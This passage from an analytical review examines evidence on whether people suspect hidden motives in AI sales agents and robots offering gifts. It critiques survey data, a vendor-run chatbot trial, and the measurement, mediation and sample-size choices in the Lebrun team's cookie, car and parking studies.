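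Luo and colleagues found that customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Neither judgment amounts to a belief that the chatbot had an ulterior motive. Knowledge is a matter of competence. Empathy is closer to motive, because a caller who doesn't care about a customer may be willing to sell her a loan she can't afford, but a caller can lack empathy without hiding anything. The human callers were also just as plainly trying to sell something.

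Telling customers later reduced the damage, which also suggests that hidden motives were not their main concern. By then they had already heard the chatbot handle the conversation, which would ease doubts about its ability. Worry about hidden aims should have made a late disclosure at least as bad as an early one, because the company had been hiding something from them. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less badly, which fits doubts about ability, though experience could ease fears about motives too.

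Some customers may have refused without forming either belief. *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (2025) links negative reactions to artificial sales agents with speciesism, or prejudice against nonhumans, and advises companies to target less speciesist people with such agents. Someone with this prejudice might hang up on a chatbot they consider honest and well informed.

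The sales records don't show why a customer declined. One person may turn down a loan because the call sounds like a scam and another because she doubts that a machine can answer a question about interest rates, and the company records a lost sale in both cases. Luo and colleagues' measures of knowledge and empathy narrow the possible reasons, but a direct question about motive would have been more useful.

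Newer evidence suggests that an AI can match human staff even when it tells customers it is an AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent using a language model trained on millions of commercial conversations, on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. Twenty of these sites already had staffed live chat, and their visitors were randomly assigned to either the staff or Javo, whose greeting included the words "I'm an AI shopping assistant".

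Among visitors who sent a message, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a promising sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. The 95% interval for the relative difference runs from -5% to +6%, so a loss close to the one in Luo's experiment is very unlikely. Customers who rated the conversation gave Javo 4.42 out of 5 for satisfaction and staff 4.43.

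Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review or registration. The margin for declaring Javo no worse than the staff is 10% in the design and 7% in the results, but the interval satisfies both.

Even taken at face value, the trial doesn't show that disclosure has stopped mattering. Javo always disclosed that it was an AI, so we don't know how much it would have sold otherwise. The disclosure may have lost it some customers, while selling well won it others. Visitors also chose whether to chat, so those who distrusted AI could ignore it. The financial company, by contrast, telephoned its customers, who may have been warier because they hadn't asked for the call.

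In another part of the trial, Tannenbaum compared Javo with an agent running on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI language model. Both used the same chat window, greeting and disclosure, so visitors had the same initial reasons to wonder about their motives. The comparison therefore gives some idea of how much selling ability matters by itself. Among visitors who sent a message, Javo's rate of sales and leads was 21.6% higher. Javo asked what customers needed before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the other agent.

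A better salesperson may also seem more sincere, so this comparison doesn't rule out perceived motives entirely. But it shows that two machines' sales can differ by a fifth even when customers know the same things about their identities. A difference in sales between an AI and a human therefore doesn't show whether customers suspected the AI more or less.

### Whom shoppers think an AI agent serves

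Surveys can ask about beliefs directly. The largest recent one is *AI Consumer Research*, which the research firm Yonder carried out in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority, the United Kingdom's financial regulator. It covered 5,026 adults with bank accounts. Asked how concerned they were that AI tools in financial services would "recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than me", 63% answered 5 or higher on a seven-point scale.

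People were about equally worried about nearly everything on the list, so this result may not reflect widespread suspicion of hidden motives. Slightly more people were concerned about misuse of personal data (68%) and having no protection if something went wrong (67%). Almost the same share were concerned about expensive mistakes (62%), which involve no bad motive. Some respondents may have had a specific suspicion about whom the AI serves, while others may just have been uneasy about AI and money.

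How people used the advice is a better guide to how much their worries matter. The survey asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the advice with information from the provider or another source, 14% to 25% followed the AI's suggestion, and no more than 6% ignored it. Their caution mostly led them to check the advice rather than reject it, although some apparently checked it with the companies selling the products. These respondents had all chosen to use AI, so the most suspicious consumers were probably not among them.

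People were also less willing to use an AI that acted alone within goals they had set (20%) than one that only made recommendations (36%). In the car experiment, buyers were somewhat more suspicious of an independent seller, but we can't assume that the same suspicion explains these figures. The FCA's follow-up questions covered concerns such as mistakes, scams and stress, but not whose interests the AI would serve.

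In a YouGov poll of 1,414 American adults, conducted soon after Walmart launched its shopping assistant, Sparky, 41% said they did not trust AI shopping assistants at all. Only 13% mostly or completely trusted them, compared with 53% for personal recommendations and 15% for paid advertising. People thus trusted AI shopping assistants about as little as advertisements, even though an assistant could be neutral.

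Of the 56% of adults who had never used an assistant and weren't interested in one, 54% said they saw no need for it and 45% preferred human help. Fewer (30%, or about 17% of all adults) suspected its motives, worrying that it would try to sell them things they didn't need, and 24% worried that its recommendations would be inaccurate.

The advertising agency Horizon Media asked the most direct question in a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American consumers who already used AI. Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports that 76% thought AI shopping agents should work for them, but only 27% thought they did. According to MediaPost's *Horizon*, 68% believed that the agents may not act in their best interests, though the word "may" makes that statement easy to agree with. Even so, 90% were satisfied with their AI-assisted shopping. Horizon Media has an interest in finding a trust problem because it advises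 clients, which makes the high satisfaction figure more believable.

These answers don't show whom people think the AI does work for. A shopper who says an agent doesn't serve her could be thinking of the shop that installed it, a brand that paid for a recommendation or the company that built the model. The word "companies" in the FCA's question covers all three. The answers are also hard to interpret without comparable answers about human sales staff. If only 27% of shoppers thought the sales staff in a department store worked for them, the figure for AI would look unremarkable.

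People's predictions about sponsorship are a poor guide to what they do. Georgia CEO's *75% of Americans Say They Would Lose Trust in AI Shopping* (2026) reports a Harris Poll for the marketing company Quad in which three quarters of Americans said they would trust AI shopping less if its results were sponsored. In a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), more than a third also brought up trust or objectivity when they discussed advertising in chatbots. But in the eBook experiments, most people chose a sponsored book despite the label and the warning.

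People may mean what they tell pollsters but not think of it while choosing a novel. Or they may lose trust in the chatbot but take the book anyway, because it sounds good and a poor choice would matter little. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking shoppers right after a recommendation whose interests they thought it served, then comparing their answers with what they bought. For comparison, some shoppers would need to get the same recommendation from a person.

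## What the measures of suspicion can and cannot show

A student who refuses a robot's cookie may suspect a hidden aim, but her refusal doesn't prove it. Researchers have looked for suspicion in people's ratings and explanations, the offers they accept, and the money they give up to punish an unfair proposer. The table shows which judgments about the agent and its offer each measure captures.

| Measure | Agent has an intention | Intention is bad or concealed | Offer is risky |
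|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of "hidden reasons" or a "hidden agenda" | The question assumes it | Yes, mainly concealment | No |
| Rating of product risk | No | No | Yes |
| People's own explanations | If they mention an aim | If they mention a bad or secret aim | If they mention a danger |
| Accepting or refusing | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Rejecting an unfair split in a game | Indirectly | Suggests a selfish aim, but not a hidden one | No, since money can't be stale |

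A low rating of hidden reasons can mean that someone thinks a robot has no reasons for anything, or that they think it is openly trying to be kind. A high rating doesn't always mean that someone expects harm, either. In the online cookie study by Lebrun and colleagues, ratings of hidden reasons and of good intentions had a correlation of -0.78 for the man and -0.65 for the robot. The weaker correlation for the robot may mean that people were readier to think it was hiding something harmless than to think this of the man. However, the correlation may also be stronger for the man because the money changed both of his ratings more.

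Asking people to explain themselves in their own words avoids suggesting a hidden motive to them, but a person who doesn't mention a suspicion may still have one. The published counts imply that people on campus gave an average of 1.30 codable reasons each, compared with 1.44 for online participants, so they had fewer chances to mention a suspicion such as poison.

Rejections in economic games have the advantage of costing money, but studies that use them rarely measure belief as well. Thellman and de Graaf did, but their measure concerned whether the robot thought a human was deceiving it, not whether the robot was deceiving anyone.

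### How a consistent scale can lose the motive

For the mediation analyses in the car study, Lebrun and colleagues averaged the three ratings of the car with those of the seller's and the manager's hidden agendas, because the answers were consistent. Their measure of consistency was Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. If the answers to each question are about equally spread out, alpha depends only on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

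*α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

With five questions, an alpha of 0.86 requires an average correlation of only 0.55 between questions. The three questions about the car had an alpha of 0.843, which implies an average correlation of 0.64. The other seven pairs of questions therefore have an average correlation of about 0.51, and six of those pairs combine a question about the car with one about a person. Answers correlated at 0.51 share only about a quarter of their variation, so buyers could differ a good deal in whether they distrusted the car or the people selling it.

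Two invented buyers show what the average conceals.

| Buyer's opinion | Three ratings of the car | Seller's hidden agenda | Manager's hidden agenda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is faulty, but everyone is honest | 7, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| The car is fine, but both men are hiding something | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 7 | 3.4 |

The buyer who suspects nobody gets the higher suspicion score.

Suspicions of a person and of a product may be correlated because one leads to the other. Someone who thinks a stranger has poisoned a cookie will also think the cookie is dangerous. But the two suspicions are still different, so averaging them would be a poor way to measure how much people suspect the person.

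The parking study's combined score (alpha = 0.88) has the same weakness. Lebrun and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the car questions for that scenario without validating them, and they suggest using an established questionnaire such as the Perceived Danger Scale. Judging by its name, that scale would improve the measurement of risk but not of motive.

### Whether "it was programmed to" describes an intention

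Suppose a driver explains the parking robot's offer by writing, "It was programmed to offer people spaces." Under de Graaf and Malle's rule, as Lebrun and colleagues describe it, this counts as an explanation of intentional behaviour, but under the parking study's rule it counts as a mechanical one.

This choice can change a study's conclusion. If 40 out of 100 people say that a robot wanted something, 40 that it was programmed and 20 that it malfunctioned, then 80% give intentional explanations under de Graaf and Malle's rule, but only 40% give mental ones under the parking study's rule. It also affects the finding that people gave more mental explanations when a robot added $10. A person who would say "it's programmed to help drivers" without the money and "it wants something from me" with it changes category only under the parking study's rule.

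Both rules are defensible. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) points out that people can often explain the same event by a mechanism or a purpose. For example, a door opened because a woman kicked it, and she kicked it to let her friends in. Someone who gives the mechanism isn't necessarily denying the purpose. Malle's own scheme also has a category for the background to an agent's reasons, such as a person's upbringing, and programming could fit there.

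A doctoral dissertation by Zerka (2023) gives some support to de Graaf and Malle. When behaviour could have been accidental, people were at least as inclined to see it as intentional in robots as in humans. Zerka suggests that they think of a robot as a "deliberate, programmed machine", whose behaviour seems deliberate because someone programmed it.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that people attribute intentions to a robot when they don't. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) argues that researchers often infer what people attribute to robots too directly from their questionnaire answers. It describes a reductionist stance, in which a person talks about a robot's mind but believes that something non-mental makes the statement true. A driver who writes "it wants me to park there" may mean only that the software is set up to fill that space.

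For research on hidden intentions, whose aim a person has in mind matters more than whether their explanation is mental or mechanical. The answer "The owner programmed it to lure people into a dangerous street" expresses strong suspicion, but a coder following the parking study's rule could classify it as mechanical because it mentions no mental state of the robot. A better scheme would record whether people mention an aim of the robot, an aim of someone behind it, or no aim, and whether any aim they mention is bad.

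Coders also have to guess which part of the offer an answer explains. "It helps drivers" explains why a robot would point out a space but not why it would pay someone to park there. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* cites the view that explanations address why someone did one thing instead of another, yet only two explanations in the study named the alternative. Asking drivers "Why did it add the $10?" would remove much of this ambiguity.

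### Why suspicion measured after a choice may not have caused it

The mediation analyses of the car and parking data treat suspicion as a step between the offer and the choice, but people rated their suspicion only after choosing. This can lead to wrong conclusions.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept a cookie alone and 40 out of 100 accept one with two dollars. Those who refuse the money do so because being paid to eat feels undignified, and nobody suspects anything. Afterwards, everyone rates the agent's hidden reasons. People who accepted give a 3, and people who refused give a 5 because it makes their refusal seem sensible. The average is 3.8 for the cookie alone and 4.2 with the money, so the money appears to raise suspicion by 0.4 points. For either offer, people who gave a 5 refused and people who gave a 3 accepted, so each extra point goes with a fall of 0.5 in the probability of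 accepting:

*indirect effect* = 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20

Acceptance fell by exactly 20 percentage points, so the analysis attributes the whole fall to suspicion, although suspicion caused none of it.

Real participants probably had some suspicions before they chose, and many described them. But the analysis can't separate these from suspicions that people formed to justify a refusal. In the parking study, the 95% interval for the indirect effect was narrow, from -0.34 to -0.24. Lebrun and colleagues calculated it by resampling their data 1,000 times, which shows how much the estimate might vary by chance. Resampling can't correct for the order of the questions, because the order is the same in every resample.

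Asking about suspicion before the choice is also a problem, because a question about hidden reasons may make people suspicious. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to rate their suspicion first and half to choose first, then check whether the order changes either answer. This wouldn't rule out that wary people both suspect more and accept less. To rule that out, researchers have to change how suspicious people are, for example by giving some of them a good reason for the offer.

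### How many people it takes to compare a human with a robot

In the online cookie study, Lebrun and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the money put people off the man's offer and the robot's. They conclude that the effect of the agent on people's choices "does not change depending on the level of the Offer", but the sample was much too small to support this.

The estimated difference was 0.404 in log odds, which means that the money cut the odds of accepting 1.5 times as much for the man. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, was 0.444 with 466 people. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error:

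*required standard error* = 0.404 / 2.8 = 0.144

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the sample would have to grow by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors:

*required sample* = 466 × (0.444 / 0.144)² ≈ 466 × 9.5 ≈ 4,400

If the true difference was 0.404, the study had only about a 15% chance of finding it. For a study of 466 people to have an 80% chance, the money would have had to cut the odds about 3.5 times as much for the man as for the robot. The estimate of 0.404 could be far from the truth, and if the real difference is half as large, the study would need four times as many people.

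To plan their sample for the campus part of the study, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 13 sample sizes, using the first online run as a guide. They concluded that they needed about 48 people in each of the four groups. That is reasonable for testing whether money lowers acceptance. Testing whether it lowers acceptance more for one agent than another would take about 1,100 people per group, because it requires comparing two uncertain estimates of the drop in acceptance.

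Showing that the man and the robot are nearly equal is harder still. Even if there were no difference, researchers would need around 4,800 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference larger than a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

The paper is also wrong to state that overlapping confidence intervals on its graph indicate no significant difference. For the robot, the 95% interval for accepting the cookie runs from about 44% to 62% without money and from 31% to 49% with it. These intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant (p = .044).

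Ratings contain more information than a yes-or-no choice, so they can detect smaller differences. With the same 466 people, ratings of hidden reasons were precise enough to show that the money raised them more for the man than for the robot. Ratings of the statement "I would eat the cookie" were not precise enough for the same comparison. The money lowered their average by 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but the published standard errors imply that any difference between its effects for the man and the robot has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the average effect.

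A finding of no significant difference between human and robot can therefore mean that people are equally wary of both, or that they are moderately warier of one and the study did not detect the difference. In the cookie data on acceptance, neither is much more likely than the other.

### Imagined offers and answers that AI may have written

People who imagine an offer don't risk food poisoning or a stolen car, and they don't have to refuse anyone to their face. None of the 236 people who imagined being offered two dollars with the cookie mentioned manners when explaining their choice, compared with 9 of the 114 who received the offer in person. Politeness may lead some people to accept a real offer they distrust.

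Lebrun and colleagues cite a review by Li in which 79% of 39 effects favoured robots that were physically present and 10% favoured robots that weren't. These effects don't show whether presence changes suspicion. In the cookie study, only online participants rated the agent's hidden reasons, and the car and parking studies took place entirely online, so all of these ratings describe robots that people saw in a picture.

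The cookie study tested whether meeting the agents in person changed the difference between the money's effect on acceptance rates for the man and for the robot. The estimate was close to no change, but its 95% interval runs from about a quarter as large to 4.5 times as large, so the test provides almost no evidence either way.

Another weakness of online surveys is that the answers may not come from people. According to the cookie paper, bots' written responses might fool both human and AI detectors. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Sharon Temtsin, Vonasch and Bartneck, Frontiers in Robotics and AI, 2024) addresses this problem. The cookie and parking studies both used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, but a person can pass one and then paste in answers from a chatbot. The parking study also excluded 20 people who didn't give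 a meaningful explanation of the offer, but a language model would easily pass that check.

Random answers would make differences between groups look smaller. Answers written by a language model could be worse, because its training data includes many warnings about strangers offering sweets, and it could produce the suspicion that researchers expect. If a model wrote one answer in ten, and the money moved all of those answers from 1 to 7, they would add 0.6 points to the average rise in suspicion. Ratings of hidden reasons rose by 1.76 points for the man and 1.13 for the robot, so AI-written answers at that rate couldn't fully explain either rise. In the most extreme case, they could explain nearly all of the gap between the two. There is no evidence that this happened, and the campus study, which didn't have this problem, also found that money lowered acceptance.

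### One research team and one familiar robot

Most of the evidence on over-generous robots comes from a single team. Lebrun's own list, *Publications*, includes seven papers on phantom costs with robots from 2024 to 2026, all with Lebrun as first author. Vonasch, who helped develop the underlying theory, is an author of six. The team registered its plans for the cookie, car and parking studies in advance and published results that contradicted its predictions, which makes the work more credible. But when the same people design every study, a problem with a question or a coding rule can carry over from one to the next.

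The main online studies, including the one on plausible explanations, had about 2,300 Americans in their final samples, roughly ten times as many people as took part in New Zealand. Every study used a Nao or a robot resembling it, and only the parking study included other robots. Other teams have also found that people see weaker or less selfish motives behind AI sellers, so the evidence for the general pattern doesn't come only from Lebrun and colleagues. But those teams mostly studied ordinary sales, not unexplained gifts.

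### A design that would separate motive from risk

A better experiment would vary the motive and the risk independently. A man or a robot could tell passers-by, "A local bakery asked me to give away these cookies." Unlike the story about leftovers, this explanation would be believable from either of them, but it still wouldn't account for an extra two dollars.

The man or robot would tell half the people that it had decided to add the two dollars. The rest would watch a wheel spin to determine whether they got the money, and the researchers would compare the winners with the people told that the agent had chosen to give it to them. Both groups would get the same offer of a cookie and money, but only the agent's choice would be evidence of its motives. Separately, half the cookies would be sealed in a wrapper and half would be loose, which changes the risk of eating one.

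If people suspect the agent's motives, they should refuse more often when it chose to add the money than when the wheel decided, and some of that difference should remain even when the cookie is sealed. If they fear only the cookie, sealing it should matter much more than who decided on the money. If being paid to eat seems strange to them, they should be about as reluctant when the wheel decides as when the agent does. The wrapper might make people less suspicious of the agent, since a sealed cookie is harder to poison. The researchers would therefore still need to ask participants about both motive and risk.

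Studies should ask participants whether the agent had any aim, whether it was hiding one, and whether it wanted to benefit itself or to cause harm. They should ask the same about the bakery. They should also ask separately whether the cookie might make someone ill even if nobody meant harm. Researchers should analyze the answers separately, and half the participants should answer these questions before choosing.

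Detecting a difference between the man and the robot as large as the one in the cookie study would again take about 4,400 people. A first experiment could use only the robot. About 300 people, not many more than the 224 who took part on the New Zealand campus, would be enough to detect whether the robot's decision to add the money halved the odds of acceptance.
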